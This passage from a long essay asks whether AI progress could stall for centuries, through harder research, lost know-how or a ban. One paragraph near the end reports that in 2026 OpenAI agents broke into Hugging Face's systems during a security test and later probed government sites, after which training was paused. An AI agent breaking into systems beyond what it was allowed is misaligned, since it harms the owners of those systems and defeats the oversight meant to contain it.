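Compute growth might slow even if investors stayed enthusiastic. Epoch AI's essay on lead times estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a few chips immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around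 2030 as the trend implies. Some projects may be moving faster. The essay gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data centre, but Epoch AI now expects the site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028.

If computing power stopped growing, AI could still improve. The proportional rule implies only that the long-run exponential rate of progress would fall to zero, and progress can continue more slowly than any exponential rate. The equation behind the forecast describes what would happen in that case.

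### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have a standard way to describe how research becomes technology:

growth rate of A = θ · R · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of algorithms, and R is research effort, the amount of research work people and machines do each year. The constant θ sets how productive research is to begin with. The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as the technology advances. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage growth. If β is 2, doubling A cuts the growth from a given effort to a quarter, so the next doubling needs four times as much effort as the last.

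Research has been getting harder in many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times over the period studied, so each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before, which corresponds to a β of only about 0.2. The number of researchers needed grew so much mainly because there were so many doublings. For the US economy as a whole, the paper estimates β at about 3, so each doubling of productivity needs around eight times the research effort of the last.

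Software seems to lie in between. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI in which doubling research input eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by slightly less than double, so β is around 1. Ho's review found estimates on both sides of 1, with wide uncertainty. He thinks β may be lower, because the estimates assume software progress of only threefold a year. But they also count gains from larger training runs as research progress, and correcting for that would raise β.

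Suppose that β = 2, that transformative AI needs an eightfold improvement (three doublings), and that the next doubling takes 10 years at today's level of effort. If effort stays constant, the second doubling takes 40 years and the third 160, for a total of 210 years. Progress slows from about 15% a year to about 0.2%, so for most of that time people might reasonably think the technology had stopped advancing.

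It would still be improving, however. Rearranging the equation shows that A^β rises in proportion to the total effort so far. If effort stays constant, that total grows without limit, so A does too, however large β is. A higher β only means that A takes longer to reach a given level. In the example, A reaches 17 times its present level after 1,000 years and 55 times after 10,000.

The equation has no physical ceiling, which is a serious omission for chips. It applies only if transformative AI lies below whatever ceiling exists.

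### When effort shrinks

If effort instead falls by 1% a year for ever, all future effort adds up to the equivalent of 100 years at today's level. The eightfold improvement needs 210 such years, so the world never reaches it. A approaches a limit of 5.6 times its present level, even though researchers never entirely stop working.

The table shows how much depends on β. In every row the first doubling takes 10 years at today's level of effort.

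| β | Next three doublings, constant effort | Wait for an eightfold gain | Where A stops if effort shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chip density) | 10, 11.5 and 13 years | 35 years | 95 times today's level |
| 1 (roughly, software) | 10, 20 and 40 years | 70 years | 11 times |
| 2 (the example) | 10, 40 and 160 years | 210 years | 5.6 times |
| 3 (US economy) | 10, 80 and 640 years | 730 years | 4.1 times |

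Such a plateau can be permanent only if total future effort is finite and too small to reach the threshold. For that to happen in the example, effort would have to shrink by more than about 0.48% a year. If it shrank by 0.4% a year, the total would equal 250 years of effort at the starting level, and the world would reach the threshold after about 460 years. If effort shrank only to some lower level and stayed there, the total would be infinite and the world would be certain to reach the threshold, though perhaps not for thousands of years.

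Research effort could shrink because the population does. A population stays constant if women have about 2.1 children on average. If they have 1.5, each generation is nearly 30% smaller than the last, a fall of a little over 1% a year. Research effort would then shrink at about the same rate unless a larger share of people became researchers, and that share cannot grow for ever. For the decline to last centuries, birth rates would have to stay low throughout in every country that does research.

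### AI tools as researchers

A plateau would begin with today's AI tools already in use, and they can do some of the research. If they permanently doubled researchers' productivity, the 210-year wait would fall to 105 years. If effort also shrank by 1% a year, the total, including the doubling, would add up to 200 years of effort at today's rate. That is just short of the 210 needed, and A would stop at 7.8 times its present level.

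AI already seems to contribute this way. Epoch AI reports that on OpenAI's Codex project, the share of working days on which contributors merged code that would take very high effort rose from about 2% in spring 2025 to about 8% a year later. The METR study of Anthropic described earlier attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI. However, the economist Charles Jones points out in a 2026 article, summarised on the blog Conversable Economist, that electricity, computers and other inventions also automated parts of research, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year for 150 years. The historical trend therefore already includes some of the benefit of new tools, and AI might have to outdo earlier tools to shorten the wait by much.

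Unlike most earlier tools, AI can help to build better versions of itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when this feedback would make progress accelerate even if human labour and computing power stopped growing. For that to happen, the feedback has to outweigh β in the equation above. They estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9%, so progress would still slow down if other inputs stopped growing. They stress that the data are poor and that the figure has been rising.

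Even feedback below that threshold would shorten a plateau, because it partly cancels β. If feedback reduced β from 2 to 1, the eightfold improvement would take 70 years at constant effort. If effort shrank by 1% a year, the improvement would take about 120 years, whereas with β at 2 it would never happen.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that research can absorb only so much effort at a time, so adding more AI researchers helps only up to a point. However many engineers join a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try out improvements one after another. Computing power is another possible bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through one economic formula in which an unlimited supply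 of superhuman AI researchers, working with a fixed stock of chips, would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that speed, progress that would otherwise take 210 years would take seven. Both bottlenecks limit how much useful research can happen in a year, but neither limits the total over all future years.

Research done by AI also does not depend on birth rates. If human research effort shrank by 1% a year but AI kept doing work worth 5% of today's total each year, humans would eventually contribute 100 years' worth of research at today's level, and AI would take about 2,200 years to supply the other 110. For all that time, people would have to keep making chips, generating power and passing on what earlier researchers had learned, and the equation assumes that no knowledge is lost.

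## Could the knowledge needed for advanced AI be lost?

If people forget some of what researchers have learned, a plateau can last forever even if research effort never shrinks. In the earlier example with β at 2, an eightfold improvement needs 210 years of research at today's level. Suppose people lose 1% of their accumulated knowledge each year, measured in years of research. Eventually they forget as much each year as they discover, and the technology stops improving at about 5.5 times its present level. Any loss above roughly 0.47% a year would keep it below the eightfold threshold.

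Whether this could happen to AI depends on how fast people lose the relevant knowledge and how easily they can get it back.

### How know-how disappears

Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* gives definitions of two kinds of knowledge by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it without meeting. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. People have to learn it by practice, usually alongside somebody who already has it.

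Tacit knowledge tends to disappear gradually. An organisation stops making something, or makes much less of it, and stops training newcomers. Experienced staff retire or change jobs. Suppliers of special parts close or switch to other products, and eventually somebody sells or demolishes the equipment. If the organisation later wants to start again, its documents may leave out details that the original staff never noticed or thought too obvious to write down.

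Organisations can also forget while they are still operating. The economist C. Lanier Benkard studied this in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), using production data for Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. Aircraft workers normally need fewer hours for each plane as they gain experience, but Lockheed's hours per plane rose after production fell in the mid-1970s. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept only about 61% of its production experience from one year to the next. At that rate, a factory that shut down would lose half its experience in about 17 months.

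This is far faster than 0.47% a year, but experience that fades so quickly is also quick to rebuild, because most of it comes from the last few years of work. If the factory reopened at its old rate of production, it would make up 39% of the shortfall in the first year and 77% within three. Lockheed also never lost the ability to build airliners, though it needed more labour to do it.

Other evidence suggests even less forgetting. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes a study of production costs for the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80, before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken the strikers' places on the production line, so the companies still had people who knew the work. However, a strike is a mild test because it is fairly short and most of the workers come back.

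### Rebuilding the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because some countries have had to build them without experienced staff. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped and designers did not pass their skills on to a new generation, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat some of the original inventing, even with the old documents.

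Some of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. As MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, most of the relevant physics was in place by early 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that designing a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the unexpected work was engineering, such as casting high explosives without cracks or bubbles.

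The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American bomb, using a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. Britain took five years, even though it had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos. The explosive parts of its bomb shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. China, which had no detailed design, took about nine years.

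American nuclear weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with a suitable background in physics needs five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found it impossible. By one designer's count, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. A group that small could easily be lost, but it would also be easy to maintain by training one or two people a year, if careers last 35 years.

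MacKenzie acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. Each new nuclear state also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can say how much of the time it spent making up for missing know-how. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgment. Every country's first test seems to have worked, which would be surprising if hands-on contact with an earlier programme were necessary. The chronology also leaves out any country that tried to build a bomb and gave up.

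The United States later had to recover know-how of its own. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. In 2000 NNSA set out to make the material again. It considered developing a substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before.

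The new plant opened about a year late, and in 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems. The first refurbished warhead followed in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The work ran $69 million over budget, and a third of that was spent on a substitute material after all. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA says that it has solved all the production problems and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

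The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a Los Alamos journal on how staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. According to the journal, following the records had failed because one of the original ingredients contained an essential impurity that modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have told their successors about it even if they had stayed.

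GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes a similar loss. After the Rocky Flats plant closed in 1989, the United States could no longer make plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads. In 1996 Los Alamos was told to restore the capability, and the first new pit entered the stockpile in 2007.

### The Tasmanian model

Tasmanians may have lost know-how and not recovered it for thousands of years. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia after the last ice age. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that over roughly the next 8,000 years its societies lost valuable skills and technologies, probably including bone tools, fishing spears and cold-weather clothing. The island had about 4,000 people in the 18th century, according to *Discover* magazine, as quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012).

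Henrich's explanation is that the population was too small. A tutorial on his model, *Demography and cultural gain / loss*, gives the example of fishhooks, which are hard to make. If only a few people make them well, the skill can easily die out, but in a large population somebody else will usually carry it on.

In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Copying is imperfect, so a typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α. But learners vary, and a few do better than the person they copied. How much they vary is called β (unrelated to the β in the research equation). The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With *N* learners, average skill *z* changes in each generation by

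Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term pulls skill down and the second pulls it up. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the bell-like distribution Henrich assumed, and ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*. Skill stays level when the two terms cancel, which happens at a critical population of

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

If β is 1 and 4,000 people all learn from one another, the second term is 8.87. A fairly easy skill with an α of 8 would then improve by 0.87 per generation, and a harder one with an α of 10 would decline by 1.13. The critical population is about 1,700 for the easy skill and 12,400 for the hard one. These values are made up, but they show how a society could keep improving its simple tools while losing its complicated ones.

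Archaeologists and anthropologists have disputed whether this happened. Dwight Read argued that Tasmanian technology was adequate for the conditions on the island, and that differences between hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population size. Henrich (2006) replied in defence of the model and explained that by "skill" he had also meant knowledge. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology*, reviewed the evidence on hunter-gatherers and also found that environment mattered more than population size. Defenders of the model answer that such comparisons count only each group's own members, although many groups were in close contact with their neighbours and could learn from them too.

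The result also depends on learners being able to find and copy the best maker. If all children learned only from their own parents, *N* would drop out of the equation, and a large population would have no advantage. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small populations generally lose skills, but the model is still a clear way to work out when they would.

### Papers, weights and people

Written and digital records would make the critical population for AI much smaller, because learners can copy software exactly and study the work of experts who have died. If records reduced the α of the harder skill above from 10 to 3, its critical population would fall from 12,400 to 11.

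AI researchers have recorded a great deal of their knowledge. Papers describe the main methods, and anyone can download the code for many of them. In 2020 the software platform GitHub stored a snapshot of its public code in a former coal mine in Svalbard, in the Arctic, on film designed to last 1,000 years. The snapshot predates GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released later that year, but it includes early versions of the Transformer.

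Open-weight models preserve more than papers do, because a weight file is the trained system itself. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. Thousands of people and companies keep copies. If every closed developer shut down tomorrow, users would still have models months behind the frontier.

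But the weights do not include everything needed to build a better model. Developers often keep their training data and methods secret, and much of the skill lies in judgments such as which data to use and what to do when a large training run goes wrong. The December 2024 technical report for DeepSeek's V3 model lists roughly 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. A group of that size could retire without successors if nobody trained large models for a generation.

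Losing the knowledge needed for advanced AI would require a very severe stagnation in AI development. Even if models stopped improving, users would want ones that knew about recent events, so companies would keep training new models, though perhaps only at the same scale. Universities can teach the basic methods on small models, and staff who change employers take their know-how with them. Knowledge about the largest training runs is most at risk, because few people have worked on them and companies have little reason to publish what they learn.

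### Chips

Chipmaking knowledge would be easier to lose. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. A war in Taiwan could both destroy factories and scatter the people who run them.

TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests how hard it is to move such know-how. In 2023 the company postponed production at its first plant there from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Once the plant was running, a TSMC executive said its share of usable chips was slightly higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The move took about five years from the project's announcement in 2020, even with experienced people available.

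Starting without the original manufacturer's help takes longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

If the world lost EUV, it could fall back on older machines, which both ASML and Nikon make. TSMC used this older method for Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, so chipmaking would be set back by several years. Existing chips would also keep working for a time. If all production stopped and 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, about half would still work after 13 years. Engineers would have to restore production before the rest wore out, or AI would become scarcer even with every model safely stored.

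A plateau in AI would not by itself cause this knowledge to be lost, because phones, cars and computers need chips too, and their makers would keep paying for the factories and the people who run them.

### Does using AI wear away skill?

People can also lose skills because machines take over the practice that maintains them. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI in some colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

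Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the centres were busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. This may be why doctors found fewer growths. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect would persist or whether a few weeks of practice without AI would reverse it.

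Software developers may be affected too. In a January 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it averaged 67%. Programming is closer to the skills that AI research needs, but these developers were learning something new rather than forgetting something they knew.

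*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a theoretical model to examine a longer-term danger. In the model, people need both general knowledge, which the whole community shares, and knowledge of their own situation to make good decisions. When people make the effort to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to general knowledge. AI gives them good advice about their situation directly, so they make less effort, and general knowledge stops growing or shrinks. Learning about their own situation then becomes less useful, because each kind of knowledge is more useful when combined with the other, and people make even less effort.

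In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort to learn readily enough. Each person is better off relying on the advice, but nobody considers what others lose when they themselves stop learning. The economy then remains without general knowledge, a condition resembling an absorbing state, even though people still receive good personal advice. An AI plateau could make this worse, since AI that had stopped improving might still be good enough to discourage people from learning.

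However, the conclusion assumes that general knowledge is a by-product of ordinary people's efforts. In reality, universities and companies pay specialists to produce it, and AI systems increasingly help them. If specialists became scarce, employers would have a reason to pay them more, which would attract new ones. Even in the model, better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn make a collapse less likely. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, but nobody has yet measured whether it operates across a whole society.

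### How long recovery takes

In most of the documented cases, people who wanted the missing know-how obtained it within about a decade.

| What people were trying to make | What they had to start with | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Detailed American design | 4 years |
| British atomic bomb | More than 20 Los Alamos veterans | 5 years |
| Fogbank | A few records and a pilot plant | About 8 years |
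| Chinese atomic bomb | Soviet training, but no detailed design | About 9 years |
| Plutonium pits | Existing weapons laboratories | 11 years from the order, 18 from the loss |
| Tasmania's lost tools | No writing and no outside contact | Not recovered in about 8,000 years |

Losses that people can repair this quickly would lengthen a plateau only modestly. Suppose the world lost the know-how for advanced AI once a century and took 20 years to recover it each time, nearly twice as long as Los Alamos needed for the pits. If research then resumed where it had stopped, a 200-year wait would become about 240 years. The plateau would be permanent only if the losses were almost continuous or recovery were impossible.

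Continuous loss is unlikely while copying is cheap. In the example, progress would stop if 0.47% of all accumulated research were lost each year. That research includes papers, code and weights, which people can keep almost indefinitely by copying them to new drives. Hands-on experience fades fastest, but people can rebuild it by doing the work again.

Recovery would be impossible only in conditions more like Tasmania's, with few people, no records and no outsiders to learn from. But the successful recoveries all took place in countries that had working industries and governments that badly wanted the result. A country could lack those industries after a global catastrophe, or lack the motive after a change in politics.

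Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that to make nuclear disarmament as hard as possible to reverse, countries should dismantle the whole network of materials, skills and institutions behind the weapons, which includes letting tacit knowledge fade. If governments agreed to do the same with advanced AI, a country that broke the agreement might need years to regain the lost abilities. That would give other countries time to respond, but they would still have to stop it.

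## Could a ban or a world government hold AI back for centuries?

A ban on advanced AI could prolong a plateau even if people knew how to end it. Governments would have to agree to the ban, catch anyone who broke it, and keep doing so for as long as the plateau lasted. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom considers a decision to stop as one possible reason civilisation might level off permanently, but he thinks anyone who gives that reason has a lot to explain.

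For a halt to last, enough people would have to become unwilling to continue developing the technology, although innovation now looks almost unstoppable. Their decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement, and later generations would have to keep to it for tens of thousands of years or more on Bostrom's timescale. Whatever made the halt possible must also not transform the human condition. If governments used mind-control technology to change what people wanted, or watched everybody on Earth to keep history on a planned path, the resulting world might be as different from today's as the one they had prevented.

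Bostrom was considering a halt to technology in general. A ban on AI alone would be narrower, and it could sustain a plateau for two or three centuries without being permanent. But enforcing a ban is more awkward for AI than for most technologies, because AI is so useful for surveillance. Under Karnofsky's long definition, AI-based surveillance can itself be transformative, so a government that used AI to police a ban could cause the transformation it was trying to prevent.

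### Old bans and modern ones

Writers on technology often cite Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, as a country that gave up guns. AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists a 250-year firearms ban in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) cites Jared Diamond's account, in which Japan almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the government rearmed.

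"Ban" is probably too strong a word for Tokugawa Japan's restrictions on guns. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell describes villagers who kept many guns, largely to protect crops from animals. The shogunate controlled who could own them. Japan fought hardly any wars for two centuries, so its armies had little use for guns, and restraint did the country little harm until a stronger foreign power appeared.

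Japan's policy of seclusion was stricter. In the 1630s the shogunate forbade Japanese people to leave the country, and it soon limited trade with Europe to Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. The policy lasted about 215 years, until the United States forced Japan to open its ports in 1854. European science still got in through Dutch books, especially after the shogunate relaxed its rules on foreign books in 1720.

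China's Ming dynasty banned private overseas trade in 1371 and kept the ban, with varying strictness, for 196 years. By the middle of the 16th century, smuggling and piracy were so common along the coast that in 1567 the government legalised private trade through a port in Fujian. The Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming, imposed its own ban in the 1650s and lifted it in 1684.

Japan and China each kept a restriction in place for about two centuries. But each government was making rules for its own subjects and didn't have to persuade a rival to adopt them. American warships ended the Japanese policy, and smugglers wore down the Chinese one. A ban on AI would face both pressures unless every capable country joined it.

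Modern restrictions cover more countries but are much younger. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited editing genes that children would inherit, and none explicitly permitted it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm survived because the breach affected only a few children. One breach of an AI ban could matter far more, because anyone who obtained the trained model could copy it.

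The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. India tested its first nuclear device four years later, and Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons since, though South Africa dismantled its own. The treaty has still done better than many people expected. By Maas's count, countries have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. However, the treaty allows five countries to keep their weapons, which they have continued to improve. If governments copied this arrangement for AI, a few countries would keep working on it, and the plateau might end in one of them.

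### Technologies that people chose not to build

Many decisions to stop needed no treaty. Maas describes how the United States abandoned a project that had put half a billion copper needles into orbit to safeguard its radio communications. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Inventors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In a later online comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed further checking.

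He argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. They remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but forget the projects that nobody finished. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he finds a few cases in which states stopped because of risks, treaty commitments, their international standing or public pressure. In other cases, they stopped because of cost, political instability or bureaucratic infighting. This second group is less useful as precedent, since few people would call it restraint to drop a project that wasn't worth the money.

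The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly fall on others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It estimates the value that countries and global organisations have passed up at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and dates the restraint from either 1974 or 2006. If these figures are right, large incentives do not always lead people to use a technology. But the restraint has lasted about 50 years at most, and the benefits would be spread over the whole world, so no single company has been losing a fortune by waiting.

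*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test treatments. People have limited their use of nuclear power and challenge trials but haven't abandoned either. Many countries run nuclear power stations, and in 2021 British researchers infected volunteers with the virus that causes COVID-19.

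Maas does not expect AI to be easy to give up. The technologies that states voluntarily gave up often took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and brought in no money along the way. Sometimes a single institution controlled development, or the public disliked the idea. But AI developers earn money from intermediate models, and dozens of companies in several countries compete to build better ones.

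A long plateau might weaken some of these obstacles. If models had not improved for 30 years, fewer investors would have money at stake, and voters would lose little from a ban. But the ban would also be easier to repeal once a promising new method appeared.

### How much political will there is

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning.

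The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty a month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together would have cost about $480,000 in 2023.

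An unregistered cluster of that size would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit, so small groups could not exceed it by much at first. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so over time developers could build more capable systems without exceeding the limit. The treaty would therefore also prohibit some AI research. That ban would be harder to enforce, because researchers can do much of the work with a laptop and a few rented chips. The institute admits that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

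Supporters of both proposals want development to wait only until it is safe, so if all went to plan, governments would eventually lift the ban and the plateau could end. Maas notes that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have generally thought that people should build advanced AI eventually. They might favour giving it up for good if they thought making it safe was astronomically unlikely.

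AI companies stopped some of their work for short periods in 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after that run restarted, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to coordinate the speed of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Later that month, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume when it was confident that it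 had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that companies can stop at short notice when something goes wrong. But they lasted only weeks, came with plans to restart, and did not prevent a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November. Competition makes longer pauses unattractive. In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only with a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Governments have not removed that pressure. The accord that President Trump signed with six technology companies at the end of September is voluntary. It commits them to internal controls and outside auditors but does not limit what they may build.

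### How long the enforcers would last

Even if governments agreed on a ban, it would depend on states, which do not last for ever. Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011). They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifetimes were roughly exponentially distributed, so an old empire was about as likely to collapse in a given year as a young one.

Suppose a ban needs three great powers and fails as soon as one of them collapses. Three is a plausible number while a few countries control the supply of advanced chips, though that may change over centuries. If each power lasts 220 years on average, each has a 0.45% chance of collapsing in any year, so the ban has a hazard rate of about 1.4%. The chance that it holds for 200 years is

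exp(−3 × 200/220) ≈ 0.07

or 7%. On average, it would last 73 years.

A ban can survive a government's collapse if the next government renews it, as the Qing did with the Ming restrictions on sea trade. Governments can also change their policies without collapsing. The United States prohibited alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban 13 years later, and North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty 18 years after joining. The table shows the effect of these possibilities.

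| Who has to keep the ban going | Chance of lasting 100 years | 200 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power | 63% | 40% | 10% |
| Three powers | 26% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Three powers, if four out of five new governments renew the ban after a collapse | 76% | 58% | 26% |
| Three powers, each with an extra 1% chance a year of changing its mind | 1.3% | 0.02% | Almost none |

The last row is probably the most realistic for an ordinary treaty, and even a 1% chance a year would make these governments unusually consistent. A ban could last much longer if people came to see it as a moral rule, as they now see the prohibition of slavery. Each new government would then probably keep it without much debate.

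Unlike Arbesman, Marten Scheffer and colleagues found in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) that the risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off. They studied hundreds of premodern states. If modern states behave the same way, a ban agreed by young states would be safer in its first decades than the table suggests, but its risk of failing would grow as those states aged. Neither study covers modern industrial states, so the 220 years is only a rough guide.

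### A world government

A single world government would have no treaty partners to lose and no foreign rivals to overtake it. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a related argument about totalitarian states in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In an earlier summary on Econlib (2005), he argued that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived partly because of real weaknesses, but could have lasted much longer with more careful leaders.

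Totalitarian states were very stable under committed leaders, but succession was their main weakness because new leaders often adopted more moderate policies. Caplan thinks this happened mainly because freer and richer countries existed alongside them. Senior officials were most likely to see those countries for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut off contact, but without foreign ideas it would fall behind and eventually become too weak to resist its rivals.

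A totalitarian world government could let its economy and science stagnate, since it would have no rivals to fall behind. Stagnation might even help it, because forbidding all change is simpler than working out which changes are dangerous. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states could do much the same, as in George Orwell's *1984*, as long as no free country remained.

He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one. These figures imply that he gives a single world state at most a 20% chance of emerging, since a higher chance would put his overall estimate above 5%. He offers the numbers to make debate clearer and says they rest on guesswork.

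Not every regime of this kind would hold AI back. Caplan expects rulers to want any technology that exposes secret sceptics in their own ranks, such as brain scans or genetic screening. In *1984*, one of the few scientific questions the state still researches is how to find out what someone is thinking. A government like that would have strong reasons to develop AI for its own use while keeping it from everyone else. The chance that such a regime causes a plateau is therefore smaller than the chance that one arises.

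80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses that a lasting totalitarian regime would have to achieve a lot. It would first need to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a future world government. Then it would have to eliminate foreign competition, domestic resistance, and political and social change.

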